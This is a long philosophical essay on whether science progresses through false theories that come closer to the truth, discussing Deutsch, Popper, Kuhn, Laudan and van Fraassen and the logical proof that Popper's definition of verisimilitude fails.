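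James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 model of DNA had ten pairs of bases in each turn of the helix, and later measurements in solution gave about ten and a half. The number was slightly wrong, but DNA does normally have two strands that wind around each other, although some viruses carry single-stranded DNA. KLG quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith making the same point about sugars, fats and proteins. He sees no evidence that scientists will replace, rather than extend, what they have learned about these structures.

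Claims about the past can also be divided into what happened and why. Geologists have found a crater at Chicxulub in Mexico and, in many parts of the world, a layer rich in the metal iridium from the end of the Cretaceous. An asteroid either struck then or did not, but whether it killed the dinosaurs is a question about causes. Extinct's *Consensus Schmosensus* quotes a 2010 review in which 41 authors concluded that the impact triggered the mass extinction, but the geologist Gerta Keller attributes a large part of the extinction to volcanoes in India. Vickers makes the same distinction in his conversation with Bacevic. He regards it as a fact that South America split from Africa about 140 million years ago, but says that serious disagreements can begin as soon as anyone explains why.

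Classifications depend partly on decisions. In 2006 astronomers reduced the number of recognized planets in the solar system from nine to eight by adopting a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Given a definition, it is simply true or false that something is a planet. A new definition may be more useful than the old one, but it isn't closer to the truth in the way that a better measurement is.

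So not all scientific statements are false. Anyone who thinks that Neptune exists and that DNA has two strands accepts some scientific truths. The less-wrong view implies that such truths accumulate, because whenever scientists correctly reject a theory they gain a true statement, such as "the Earth is not flat". This doesn't refute the claim that all theories are false, which concerns only whole theories, but that claim is compatible with nearly every sentence in a chemistry textbook being true.

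Vickers's list is also less exact than it looks. The Earth is slightly pear-shaped, so it is not strictly an oblate spheroid. The Sun raises tides too, a little under half as large as the Moon's. Vickers could answer that no scientist ever meant these statements to be exact, and that they are true as people understand them. If so, some settled facts are true because they are understood as approximate, which raises the question of whether Newton's law would also be true if understood that way.

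### Newton's law with a margin of error

Bird applies this method to false theories. The planets do not travel in perfect ellipses, but "the planets travel approximately in ellipses" is true, and people can know it. He argues that if a statement is approximately true, then it is simply true that the statement is approximately true.

The claim that Newton's law is approximately true can be made precise with numbers. According to general relativity, the law's error for an orbiting body depends on the strength of the gravitational field and on the square of the body's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Among the planets, both are largest for Mercury, where they are a few parts in a hundred million. So it is true that the planets' accelerations match those implied by Newton's theory to within one part in a million.

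This statement has advantages. It can be exactly true, and it will survive the replacement of general relativity, because any successor will have to agree with the same observations of the planets. It also contains what an engineer needs to send a spacecraft to Mars. On this reading, physicists kept Newton's law for slow bodies in weak fields and learned how slow the bodies and how weak the fields must be.

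But Newton could not have known any of this, because the margin depends on the speed of light, which has no special role in his theory of gravity. Saatsi (2016), in *What is theoretical progress of science?*, argues that scientists often cannot say how their theory is approximately true until they have its successor. Newton's theory was progress when he proposed it, so that progress cannot have consisted in knowing the margin.

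Saatsi gives an example of how a theory's success can mislead. Suppose a hidden network has 11 nodes, and some observable effect occurs only because 11 is a prime number between 10 and 20. A theory with 19 nodes predicts the effect, but a theory with 12 does not. Scientists would naturally conclude that there are about 19 nodes, but the theory succeeded because it was right that the number is prime.

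The margin of error also applies only to the motions, not to the force Newton used to explain them. General relativity has no such force, and it is meaningless to say that gravity is a force to within one part in a million. Someone who accepts only the corrected law can predict where Mercury will be but cannot explain why it goes there.

Part of Newton's explanation can be recovered. After Einstein, mathematicians rewrote Newton's theory so that gravity is a curvature of spacetime, without changing its predictions. In this form, as Saatsi explains, Newton's equation for gravity is what Einstein's equations become as the speed of light grows without limit. The two theories therefore share some structure as well as some numerical predictions. But stating this truth about Newton's theory requires Einstein's theory, and the shared structure doesn't include the force that Newton used to explain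 the orbits.

Another problem is that a wide enough margin of error makes almost any theory true. Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the center, predicted where the planets would appear in the sky to within a few degrees. Astronomers could have kept the true statement that his predictions are accurate to that margin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they rejected his theory rather than keep it as "approximately Ptolemy". Deutsch wants to rank explanations, and adding margins of error to old theories yields truths about what people will observe without showing which old explanations were on the right track.

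### Can anyone know a false theory?

Most philosophers hold that knowledge is factive, meaning that a person can know only what is true. Saatsi calls this an almost universally accepted platitude. People were once sure that the Earth was flat, but they didn't know that it was. If knowledge is factive, then "scientific knowledge consists of false theories" is a contradiction, and defenders of the less-wrong view have to explain what they mean by knowledge.

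Popper answered that the word "knowledge" has two senses. Subjective knowledge is a state of a person's mind, while objective knowledge consists of theories, problems and arguments, which exist in books whether or not anyone believes them. If a computer printed tables of logarithms that nobody ever read, he would still call their contents knowledge. He also imagined a disaster that destroyed all machines and tools, along with people's memory of how to use them. People could rebuild their civilization if the libraries survived, but it would take them thousands of years if the libraries burned too.

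Popper was describing something real, because a library is more useful than blank paper. But libraries also contain books on astrology. To explain why Newton's *Principia* is a greater contribution to knowledge than a horoscope, Popper needs a way to rank theories, and his sense of "knowledge" doesn't provide one. His distinction removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help show that a false theory can be a good one.

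A defender of the less-wrong view could also keep the ordinary sense of "know". Dellsén and Norton consider the idea that scientists know that a new theory is closer to the truth than the old one. If Einstein's theory is closer to the truth than Newton's, and physicists have good enough grounds for believing this, they know it. This seems the best way to understand scientific knowledge as a ranking, but it gives up part of the original slogan. A correct ranking is a stock of true statements, so the defender can no longer say that scientists know a ranking rather than a stock of truths.

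Dellsén and Norton do not think such comparisons are enough. A theory can be closer to the truth than its predecessor and still be very far from the truth. Scientists also use the theory itself to predict and explain things, not the statement that it is closer to the truth than the previous one. And if progress consisted in knowing these comparisons, scientists would have to remember all their old theories or lose knowledge whenever they forgot one.

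They have a similar objection to Bird's account. The move from Rutherford's atom to Bohr's would add to what scientists know only if scientists had a precise, correct estimate of how close each theory is to the truth, and good grounds for it. They may have this when they measure a single quantity, such as the speed of light, more and more precisely, but they hardly ever have it for theories about what something is like.

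Dellsén and Norton therefore sketch an alternative to Bird's view that scientists know a theory is approximately true. They suggest instead that it is approximately true that scientists know the theory. Scientists believe it outright, with the kind of grounds that knowledge requires, and fall short of knowing it only because it is not quite true. Simple versions of this alternative treat a theory as either close enough to the truth or not, so they cannot account for further improvement once it is close enough. Better versions must take into account how close it is.

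On this account, Newton's contemporaries approximately knew his theory, and Einstein's successors came closer to knowing theirs. Dellsén and Norton doubt that the account will appeal to people who like Bird's view, because knowledge is no longer what accumulates. Dellsén has also proposed that progress is an increase in understanding, which comes in degrees and allows for idealized theories that are not strictly true.

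These proposals make it easier to describe what Newton had, but they all depend on some theories being closer to the truth than others. That matters much more than whether philosophers call the result knowledge, approximate knowledge or understanding.

### Is the view itself mistaken?

If all knowledge is mistaken, then the view that all knowledge is mistaken seems to be mistaken too. "Every statement is false" does refute itself, because if it were true, at least one statement would be true. But the less-wrong view needs only the weaker claim that every scientific theory is false, which does not apply to itself because it is a philosophical claim. Still, a person who holds it takes at least one general belief about science to be exactly true.

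Deutsch cannot use this exemption, because he extends fallibilism to everything people think. If a misconception is a theory with some error in it, he can accept without contradiction that his own view contains mistakes and that someone will improve on it. The improved version might be that all theories of fundamental physics so far have been false, while many statements in chemistry are true.

Fallibilism applies to itself without contradiction. In his essay for Nautilus, Deutsch points out that a fallibilist has to allow that fallibilism may be false and that there may be some belief about which nobody can be wrong. He adds that people who find this paradoxical start looking for a foundation that is certain. But allowing that an infallible belief may exist does not identify one.

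Deutsch also lists things that people might think they know infallibly, then says that all of them are false. Two of them are false as he states them. Stubbing your toe doesn't always hurt, because someone rescuing a friend in battle may not notice. And if general relativity is right, no force of gravity pulls us toward the Earth.

To make a serious point about 2 + 2 = 4, he jokes that "two plus two" isn't "four", as you would discover if you answered an arithmetic question by writing "2 + 2". Nobody denied that the two expressions are different, but the equation means that they stand for the same number, and they do. He adds, correctly, that if people were infallible about logic, nobody would ever fail a logic test, but a student's mistakes don't make any theorem false.

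Deutsch disputes Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". He argues that my knowledge that I think is really a memory of what I thought a second ago, which may be false. He also says that if I believe I am Napoleon, then the person I think must exist does not exist. But a false memory casts doubt on what I was thinking, not on whether someone exists to have the memory. Similarly, a man who wrongly believes he is Napoleon must still exist to believe it.

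These replies show that people can make mistakes about arithmetic and about themselves, which is all that fallibilism requires. They don't show that 2 + 2 = 4 is false or that a better theory will replace it. Deutsch says in the same essay that existing knowledge includes a vast amount of useful truth, so his fallibilism doesn't commit him to calling every piece of it a misconception.

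## Progress without truth: Kuhn, Laudan and van Fraassen

Bird, Saatsi and Dellsén disagree about whether anyone can know a false theory, but they agree that some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Other philosophers also rank theories as better or worse, but without assuming this. Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan think a later theory is better because it solves more problems. Bas van Fraassen thinks science aims only to be right about what people can observe.

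### Kuhn: progress without a goal

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) argues that scientists work for long periods under a paradigm, an achievement such as Newton's mechanics from which they take their model problems and solutions. No theory fits all the facts, so they tolerate some misfits, or anomalies. But if every attempt to resolve important anomalies fails, scientists may adopt a new paradigm, a change Kuhn calls a scientific revolution.

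Kuhn believed that science progresses. In a 1969 postscript, he imagines the sciences as a tree that branches out from a common trunk. An observer with no stake in either of two theories from the same line of descent could usually tell which came later, because the later one would predict more accurately, solve more problems and deal with matters further from everyday life.

Kuhn denied that science evolves toward a goal. Before Darwin, the well-known theories of evolution assumed a plan that each new stage realized more fully. Darwin explained the eye and the hand without a plan. Kuhn thought that scientists choose whichever available theory best solves their problems, and that we can likewise explain their success without supposing that they are approaching one true account of nature.

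The comparison with Darwin does not settle whether science seeks the truth, because Deutsch uses it too and thinks that science does. In *The Fabric of Reality* he compares an ecological niche to a problem, mutated genes to tentative theories and natural selection to criticism. The comparison also fits badly with Kuhn's belief in progress. Cave fish lost their eyes, and natural selection gives us no reason to call them better than their ancestors except at living in caves.

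Kuhn's stronger argument is historical. He agrees that Newton's mechanics improves on Aristotle's, and Einstein's on Newton's, as instruments for solving puzzles. But he sees "no coherent direction of ontological development" in their accounts of what exists. In some important respects, he says, general relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. Aristotle thought a stone falls because it is in its nature to move toward the center of the universe, without anything pulling it. Newton attributed the fall to a gravitational pull, and general relativity again explains it without one.

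The likeness Kuhn sees between Aristotle and Einstein counts against the view that each theory corrects its predecessor on every point, but he admits that it does not hold in all respects. Newton and Einstein agree, against Aristotle, that the Earth moves and that the same laws govern stones and planets. A theory can be closer to the truth than its predecessor overall but further away on one question.

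### Incommensurability

Kuhn also argued that successive paradigms are incommensurable, meaning there is no common measure for assessing them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Kuhn*). The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both.

One cause is that scientists keep using old words with new meanings. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. Kuhn says people who called Copernicus mad for saying the Earth moves were not simply wrong, because part of what they meant by "Earth" was something that stays in place.

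Kuhn uses the same point against the claim that Newton's theory is a special case of Einstein's. If physicists assume that all speeds are small compared with that of light, Einstein's equations turn into equations that look like Newton's. But the symbol for mass still stands for Einstein's mass, which can be converted into energy, whereas Newton's mass is always conserved. Kuhn concludes that physicists have derived Einsteinian statements with the same form as Newton's laws, not Newton's laws themselves.

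He also objects to rescuing old theories by limiting them to the cases and the precision that scientists have already tested. Chemists could have rescued any discarded theory this way. Scientists who trusted their theory only where they had already tested it could never be surprised, so they would never learn where it fails. This is a good reason for scientists to make claims that go beyond their evidence, but it does not show that a limited version of Newton's law is false, or that it is useless to an engineer.

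Incommensurable theories can still be compared. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, because no unit fits a whole number of times into both, but the diagonal is longer. Similarly, astronomers can calculate where Newton's and Einstein's theories each place Mercury and observe which is closer, without first agreeing on what "mass" means.

Kuhn accepted much of this. In the postscript he compares the supporters of rival theories to speakers of different languages, who can learn to translate. He complains that philosophers have read him as saying that the two sides cannot communicate and that they choose without good reasons. He meant that no rule forces them to reach the same verdict. Two scientists may both value accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness but weigh them differently, without either making a mistake.

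The Stanford entry says that incommensurability rules out the view that later theories are closer to the truth. This does not seem to follow if scientists can translate between theories. But incommensurability does make closeness to the truth harder to define, because any definition that compares what two theories imply needs a language that can express both theories.

### What chemists lost with phlogiston

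Kuhn's other reason for doubting a simple ranking is that a new theory may fail to explain things that the old one explained. His main example is phlogiston, a substance that most eighteenth-century chemists thought escapes from things when they burn. They believed that ores were kinds of earth, which became metals by absorbing phlogiston when heated with charcoal. Kuhn points out that this explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Iron, copper and lead came from different earths but had common properties because they all contained phlogiston.

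The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier reversed this account. He held that metals are elements, and that a metal heated in air combines with part of the air, which he named oxygen. This explained why the metal becomes heavier, which is puzzling if it loses something. By 1789 the vast majority of chemists had accepted his theory, according to the standard account quoted in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*. But iron, copper and lead now had no ingredient in common, so chemists could no longer explain why they are alike. Kuhn adds that for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not treat failure to explain the qualities of compounds as a fault in a theory.

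| Question | Phlogiston chemistry | Lavoisier | Chemistry today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are metals alike? | They all contain phlogiston | No answer | Some of their electrons move freely through the metal |
| Why does a metal gain weight when it is heated in air? | No agreed answer | It takes up oxygen | It takes up oxygen |
| Why does charcoal turn ore into metal? | It supplies phlogiston | It removes oxygen | It removes oxygen, and the metal regains electrons |

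Modern chemists have recovered the lost explanation in a different form. Metals shine and conduct electricity because they contain electrons that are free to move, and a metal that burns gives up electrons to oxygen. *Lost in Innovation*, a forum post on the case, concludes that phlogiston chemists and Lavoisier each had one part of modern chemistry. This is a little generous to the phlogiston chemists, since the electrons stay in the compound instead of escaping into the air as phlogiston was supposed to.

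Phlogiston chemists could not say how phlogiston makes a metal shine, but their explanation had some value because the same substance also accounted for burning and for the smelting of ores. That made it better than the explanation given by the doctor in a Molière joke that Kuhn recalls, who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency".

A new theory that solves every problem the old one solved, and some others, is better however much each problem matters. If it loses even one solution, whether it is better depends on how much that problem matters compared with the ones it newly solves. A chemist who cared most about weights and gases had reason to prefer Lavoisier's theory, while one who wanted to understand the qualities of substances had some reason not to. Kuhn therefore asks, "Which problems is it more significant to have solved?" He thinks that scientists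 will not accept a new paradigm unless it keeps most of the old one's ability to solve problems, so most losses are small compared with the gains. Even so, some theories cannot be ranked without first deciding which problems matter more.

The loss causes the same difficulty for people who rank theories by closeness to the truth. Phlogiston chemists were right that metals share something that they give up when they burn, and Lavoisier's theory left this truth out. So the loss does not favor Kuhn's ranking over a ranking by closeness to the truth.

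### Laudan: counting solved problems

The philosopher Larry Laudan tried to turn the solving of problems into a measure of progress in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a critical commentary on the book, summarizes his theory. Science aims to solve problems, and a theory is better the more problems it solves and the more important they are. The problems are of two types. Empirical problems are about the world, such as why metals are alike. Conceptual problems are faults in a theory itself, for example if it contradicts itself or conflicts with another well-established theory. Laudan's measure amounts to this:

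effectiveness = solved empirical problems − anomalies − conceptual problems

Each item counts in proportion to its importance. A theory solves an empirical problem if it implies, at least roughly, the fact that needs explaining, whether or not the theory is true. A failure counts as an anomaly mainly when a rival theory has succeeded, so Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds began to count heavily against Newton's theory in 1915, when general relativity explained them.

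By this measure Einstein's theory clearly beats Newton's. Both account for the tides and the main motions of the planets, but only Einstein's gives the right figures for Mercury's orbit and for how much starlight bends near the Sun. Newton's theory also has the conceptual problem that its gravitational force acts instantly across any distance. Einstein's theory conflicts with quantum mechanics, but few physicists would think this outweighs its advantages.

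Newton's own victory over René Descartes is less clear. Descartes thought that a whirlpool of fine matter carries the planets around the Sun, which explained why they all go around in the same direction. Newton's law allows either direction, and he offered no mechanism for the attraction. Kuhn notes that Newton's theory was not generally accepted on the Continent until more than half a century after its publication. By Laudan's measure this delay looks reasonable, since Newton's critics were pointing to real losses in explanation.

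But the result depends on how one divides up the problems and how important each one is. The likeness of metals is one problem, or three if shine, softness and the conduction of heat count separately. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* gives a case from chemistry. Lavoisier's theory that oxygen makes a substance an acid had one major conceptual problem, that hydrogen chloride and its relatives are acids but contain no oxygen. From 1840 to 1885 chemists preferred Justus von Liebig's theory, which had three such problems. Laudan could answer that Lavoisier's one problem was more serious than Liebig's three, or that Liebig's theory solved more empirical problems. He would need a reason for this other than chemists' preference for Liebig, because otherwise his measure could not explain that preference.

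Bird has a more basic objection. Medieval scholars believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. Laudan requires only that scientists think a problem is real, so he would have to say that someone who explained why the blood splits diamonds had solved a problem and made progress. Most people would say that explaining something that does not happen is not progress. To exclude such cases, Laudan would have to require that the claims to be explained are true.

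### Van Fraassen: being right about what people can see

Van Fraassen does require this, and he makes it the aim of science. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it says about observable things and events is true. By "observable" he means what human beings could perceive without instruments if they were in the right place. Jupiter's moons are observable, because an astronaut could go and see them, but electrons are not.

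Van Fraassen reads theories literally, so a theory that posits electrons is false if there are none. But he thinks scientists can accept the theory and use it in their work while believing only that it is empirically adequate. The difference between Newton's force and Einstein's curved spacetime, which caused difficulty for the less-wrong view, is not a problem for his, because neither is observable, so nobody has to believe in either.

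Deutsch (1998), in *A new fabric of reality?*, sees the same dispute in the trial of Galileo, whom the Inquisition forced to declare that his theory merely described appearances. The comparison is somewhat unfair to van Fraassen, who lets scientists believe as much of a theory as they like and says only that science does not require them to.

A bigger difficulty is that empirical adequacy does not come in degrees. Newton's theory is not empirically adequate, because it wrongly predicts the observable positions of Mercury, and Kepler's theory is not adequate either. If adequacy is all that matters, the two theories are equally bad. To say that Newton's is better, van Fraassen has to say that it comes closer to being adequate, that is, closer to the truth about observable things. This still ranks false theories by closeness to the truth, although this kind of closeness is easier to define than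 closeness to the whole truth, because many errors about observable things are numerical.

Losing an explanation does not make a theory less empirically adequate. Lavoisier's theory makes no claim about why metals are alike, so it cannot be wrong about that. By the same reasoning, a theory that makes no claims about observable things is perfectly adequate. Van Fraassen therefore also needs theories to be informative, as Popper did. The ranking is then partial again, because it cannot order two theories when one covers more and the other makes fewer mistakes.

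Empirical adequacy also covers observable things that nobody has observed yet, so Hume's problem of induction applies to it as much as to truth. *Constructive empiricism*, a critical chapter on van Fraassen, adds that he gives no guidance on which theories we should accept as adequate.

### Popper's reply: truth as agreement with the facts

In 1982 Popper wrote that he and Kuhn agreed almost completely about the role of refutations in the history of science. Their great difference was over truth. Popper held that a statement is true if it agrees with the facts, and he thought relativism, the view that truth depends on who is judging, had affected Kuhn's position. Kuhn rejected the label because he thought later theories really are better at solving puzzles. But he gave up the idea that a theory's account of what exists can match nature. He wrote that there is "no theory-independent way to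 reconstruct phrases like 'really there'".

Kuhn is right that we cannot compare a theory with nature without using some theory. This shows only that nobody can check the match from outside all theories. Neptune existed before any theory mentioned it, and the statement that it existed would have been true even then. Popper's climber in the clouds may be unable to tell whether she is on the summit, but the summit still exists. Kuhn's argument concerns whether anyone could find out that one theory is closer to the truth than another, which is a separate question from whether it is closer.

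### Deutsch's reply: why scientists change their minds

Kuhn compares a change of paradigm to a conversion that nobody can force, and he quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In the interview published by Naval, Deutsch calls this story "pure fiction". He says that it doesn't explain why scientists change theories, and that it makes them sound like women who raised their hemlines because Christian Dior told them to.

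This is unfair to Kuhn, who gives several reasons why scientists change their minds. A new theory may solve the problem that caused the crisis, or predict more precisely, or predict something nobody expected. For example, Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave implied there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk. Siméon Poisson, who opposed the theory, derived this consequence to show that the theory was absurd. The physicist François Arago then did the experiment and found the spot, and French resistance to Fresnel's theory collapsed.

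Deutsch makes a better point in a passage collected by Quotewise. Unless science is a search for explanations, he says, its success in finding ones that are "each objectively better than the last" is inexplicable. Kuhn comes close to admitting this at the end of his book, where he asks what the world must be like for science to be possible and leaves the question open.

### Would success be a miracle?

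Realists answer that theories predict well because they are at least nearly true, and that their success would otherwise be a miracle. Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, calls this the "no miracle argument" and takes success as a sign that theories describe even unobservable things truly or nearly so. Fresnel's bright spot is the kind of case that supports it. Nobody had built the spot into the theory, so it would be a strange coincidence if a theory entirely wrong about light had implied it.

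Van Fraassen replied with a Darwinian argument. Mice run from cats because mice that did not run left no descendants. Similarly, he argued, today's theories are successful because scientists dropped the unsuccessful ones, and we need no further explanation. This explains why the theories we have kept fit the results we already had, but not why they succeed with new results, such as the deflection of starlight. Nobody could have selected Einstein's theory in 1915 for a measurement made in 1919.

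The realists' argument has the same gap as Alai's calculation about Neptune. If nearly true theories are rare enough, most successful theories may still be far from the truth. Success also does not always show which part of a theory is right, as Alai admits. Laudan later listed past theories that he thought were successful without being even nearly true. So the argument gives some reason to think that a theory with surprising successes is right about something, but much less reason to think it is right about what exists.

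### Deutsch and Laudan compared

Niiniluoto thinks that progress consists in getting closer to the truth, and that solving problems is evidence of it. Laudan thinks progress consists in solving problems. Deutsch seems at first to agree with Laudan. He too starts from problems, counts a conflict with other good theories as a fault, and thinks that a failed prediction mainly damages a theory when a rival explains the result. He and Laudan would give the same verdict on Newton and Einstein, for mostly the same reasons.

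Laudan and Deutsch disagree about what counts as a solution. The myth of Demeter implies that winter comes every year, so for Laudan it solves that problem, though it may do badly on others. For Deutsch it solves nothing, because the myth would work as well with a different god. Laudan also accepts a change made only to remove an anomaly, as long as it does not create worse problems. Hall's change to Newton's law was of this kind and could count as an improvement for Laudan, but Deutsch would reject it unless it came with an explanation of why gravity should follow the new law.

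Deutsch also does not measure progress by counting solved problems, because he wants theories to explain what is really there. But in his view scientists can only hope that their better explanations are also truer. Laudan could say that this hope makes no difference to what scientists do. Deutsch could answer that it explains why they want more than a formula that fits the data, and why they kept asking how gravity works after Newton could predict the planets' motions. But this answer works only if one false explanation can be truer than another. If none can, Newton's explanation improved on Descartes's only in the problems it solved, which is Laudan's view.

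## Can one false theory be closer to the truth than another?

"There are 9 planets" and "there are 9 billion planets" are both false, but hardly anyone doubts that the first is closer to the truth. Explaining what "closer" means is much harder for a theory, which makes many claims and may get some right and others wrong. Popper offered a definition in 1963, but in 1974 two philosophers proved that, under his definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Philosophers still disagree about what should replace it.

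### Popper's definition

Popper compared what follows from two theories. The truth content of a theory is the set of its true consequences, which even a false theory has, and its falsity content is the set of its false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if one of these conditions holds:

1. A has more truth content than B and no more falsity content.
2. A has less falsity content than B and no less truth content.

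Theory A has more truth content than theory B if it has all of B's true consequences and at least one other. The comparison does not depend on how many true consequences each theory has. If each theory has true consequences that the other lacks, the definition does not rank them, so the ordering is only partial.

The definition works well for true theories. If the day is hot and rainy, "it is hot and rainy" is closer to the truth than "it is hot", because it implies everything that "it is hot" implies and more. The complete truth about a subject ranks highest, and empty truths such as "it is raining or it is not" rank lowest.

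But Popper needed to rank false theories. He thought Newton's theory kept the true consequences of Kepler's, added new ones, and avoided some of Kepler's errors, as the definition seems to require.

### Why the definition fails

Pavel Tichý, a Czech philosopher, and David Miller, Popper's later co-author, published their proofs independently in 1974. Oddie notes in *Popper on Truthlikeness* (1986) that Carl Hempel proved a slightly narrower result in 1970 but did not publish it. In *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (2022), Oddie and Cevolani give the argument in two short steps, one for each of Popper's conditions.

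An example makes both steps easier to follow. Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy, and that every day is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. One forecaster said only that it would be cold. Another said that it would be cold and rainy. The longer forecast contains an extra truth, that it is rainy. But it also has a false consequence that the shorter forecast lacks, namely "it is cold and rainy". The same thing happens with any two false theories A and B:

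1. Suppose that A has a true consequence t that B lacks.
2. Since A is false, it has at least one false consequence, f.
3. A implies both t and f, so it implies "t and f", which is false because f is false.
4. B does not imply "t and f", because it would then imply t.

A therefore has a false consequence that B lacks. Adding a truth to a false theory always adds a falsehood too, so Popper's condition 1 can never hold between two false theories.

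Now suppose that a forecaster said it would be cold and dry, and then withdrew "dry". This looks like pure gain, since "dry" was a mistake. But the original forecast implied that it would be hot or dry, which is true because today is hot. "It is cold" does not imply this, so the forecaster has lost a truth. Again the argument is general:

1. Suppose that B has a false consequence g that A lacks.
2. Since A is false, it has a false consequence f.
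3. The statement "f is false, or g is true" is correct, because f is false. B implies it, because B implies g.
4. A does not imply it. A implies f, so it would then also imply g.

B therefore has a true consequence that A lacks. Removing a falsehood from a false theory always removes a truth, so condition 2 can never hold between two false theories either.

Popper's definition also never ranks a false theory above a true one, because a true theory has no false consequences. So Newton's mechanics, which is false, counts as no closer to the truth than "it is raining or it is not".

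Counting consequences does not tell us which of two false theories is closer to the truth. Suppose a day is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which gives eight possibilities, and that today is hot, rainy and windy. If we count equivalent statements only once, the forecast "cold, rainy and windy" has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones. So does "cold, dry and still", which is wrong about everything. Every false forecast has as many true consequences as false ones, because adding "or it is hot, rainy and windy" to each false consequence pairs it with a true one.

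If theories are compared only by their truth content, as Popper was tempted to do, any addition to a false theory brings it closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer than "there are nine planets", because it also implies the true statement that there are eight planets or they are all made of green cheese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers sometimes call this the child's play objection, since anyone could improve a false theory by adding arbitrary claims to it.

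### Popper's reply

In his 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper says he accepted the criticism "within minutes of its presentation" and wondered why he had not seen the mistake himself. He kept the idea of verisimilitude. He thought people could use it without a definition, and that it was in any case "not an essential part" of his theory.

He supported this with two series of theories. In astronomy, people first thought the Earth stood still and the heavens turned around it. Copernicus had the planets move around the Sun in circles, Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton's theory came still closer to the truth. In biology, Mendel's ideas about heredity were nearer to the truth than Darwin's. Later experiments with fruit flies improved on Mendel's ideas, and the greatest steps led to the discovery of the genetic code. Popper thought we can sensibly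 say all this without defining our terms, and that definitions are worth having only when they make a theory explain more.

Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) finds this reaction disappointing, because the definition was supposed to show how science can approach the truth through a series of false theories. Critical Rationalism's post *Popper on verisimilitude* defends Popper, pointing out that nobody seems ever to have worked out the truth content of a theory in actual use, and that people who had paid little attention to verisimilitude suddenly treated it as the center of his philosophy once it ran into problems.

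Popper is right that scientists can follow his method whether or not anybody can define closeness to the truth. But elsewhere in the same book he relied on the idea to explain the success of well-tested theories, which he said are probably truth-like.

The thesis that theories become less and less wrong requires that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. It is less clear that the thesis requires a definition of closeness to the truth. People could tell that one day was warmer than another long before they had a theory of heat. If people can judge closeness to the truth in the same way, the failure of Popper's definition shows only that he explained the idea badly.

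But the proof does give a reason to be suspicious of the idea, because Popper's definition was the natural one and no pair of false theories could satisfy it. Few people would dispute his examples, either. We can say what makes Kepler's ellipses better than circles, since we can compare the positions each predicts for a planet with its actual positions. But an undefined idea does not help answer Kuhn, who thought that Einstein's account of gravity was in some important ways closer to Aristotle's than to Newton's. To answer him, Popper would have to say which similarities matter and why. The less-wrong thesis therefore does not need a general definition, but it does need an explanation of what makes particular comparisons correct.

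### Can Deutsch say that one theory is truer?

Deutsch's 2016 definition of "less true" has the same form as Popper's, with "assertions" in place of "consequences". One theory is less true than another if it makes only some of the other's true assertions and all of the other's false ones.

If a theory asserts everything that follows from it, the 1974 proof applies, and no false theory is closer to the truth than another. In that case Deutsch, who expects even our best fundamental theories to be false, could call them better explanations than their predecessors, but not closer to the truth.

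He can avoid this result by counting only what a theory asserts explicitly. Suppose tomorrow will be rainy and windy but not cold. One forecaster makes three assertions, that it will be cold, rainy and windy. Another asserts that it will be cold, dry and windy. The second forecaster's true assertions ("windy") are a subset of the first's ("rainy" and "windy"), and her false ones ("cold" and "dry") are a superset of the first's ("cold"). So the forecast with one mistake is closer to the truth than the one with two. The proof no longer applies, because "it is cold and rainy" does not count as an extra assertion.

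But now the ranking depends on how people word their theories. Suppose the better forecaster had made only two assertions, "it will be cold and rainy" and "it will be windy". Her false assertion would be "it will be cold and rainy", which the other forecaster never asserted. The other forecaster's false assertions would then no longer be a superset of hers, so neither forecast would be truer, even though the better forecaster predicted the same weather as before.

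To prevent this, Deutsch would have to break every theory down into its smallest assertions. Gustavo Cevolani, Vincenzo Crupi and Roberto Festa proposed something like this in 2011. They counted only a theory's basic consequences, which in the example are the statements about whether it is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018), by Cevolani and Festa, explains two problems with this proposal.

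Comparing theories by their basic consequences has two problems. First, it leaves most pairs unranked. "Cold, rainy and windy" gets two things right that "hot" leaves out, but "hot" gets the temperature right. Second, either-or statements have no basic consequences. "It is hot or rainy" is true and informative, but it implies neither that it is hot nor that it is rainy. It therefore ranks level with "it is raining or it is not", and with "it is cold or dry or still", a false statement that rules out only the true combination of hot, rainy and windy.

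Deutsch accepts that "truer" leaves some pairs of theories unranked, but his definition fails to rank the pairs he most wants to rank. For general relativity to be truer than Newton's theory, every false assertion in general relativity must also be in Newton's theory. If physicists discover that gravity is not exactly a curvature of spacetime, then "mass curves spacetime" will be a false assertion that Newton never made. Neither theory would then be truer than the other, however much better Einstein's predictions are. Bold new theories usually contain new false assertions, and a single one is enough to prevent a new theory from counting as truer than the old one.

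This means a theory can improve on its predecessor only by correcting some errors and adding none. Deutsch's idea is still coherent, though it would not be if he counted all consequences. He mentions the definition in passing, in a paper on experimental tests, and also says that theories are only approximately like statements. He may be willing to let a small new mistake count for less than the many old ones it replaces, but then he needs a way to weigh mistakes.

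### Counting mistakes

Tichý in 1974 and the Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen in 1976 independently suggested starting from possible states of the world instead of a theory's consequences. Each possible state resembles the actual one to some degree, and a theory is close to the truth if the states it allows are like the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the likeness approach.

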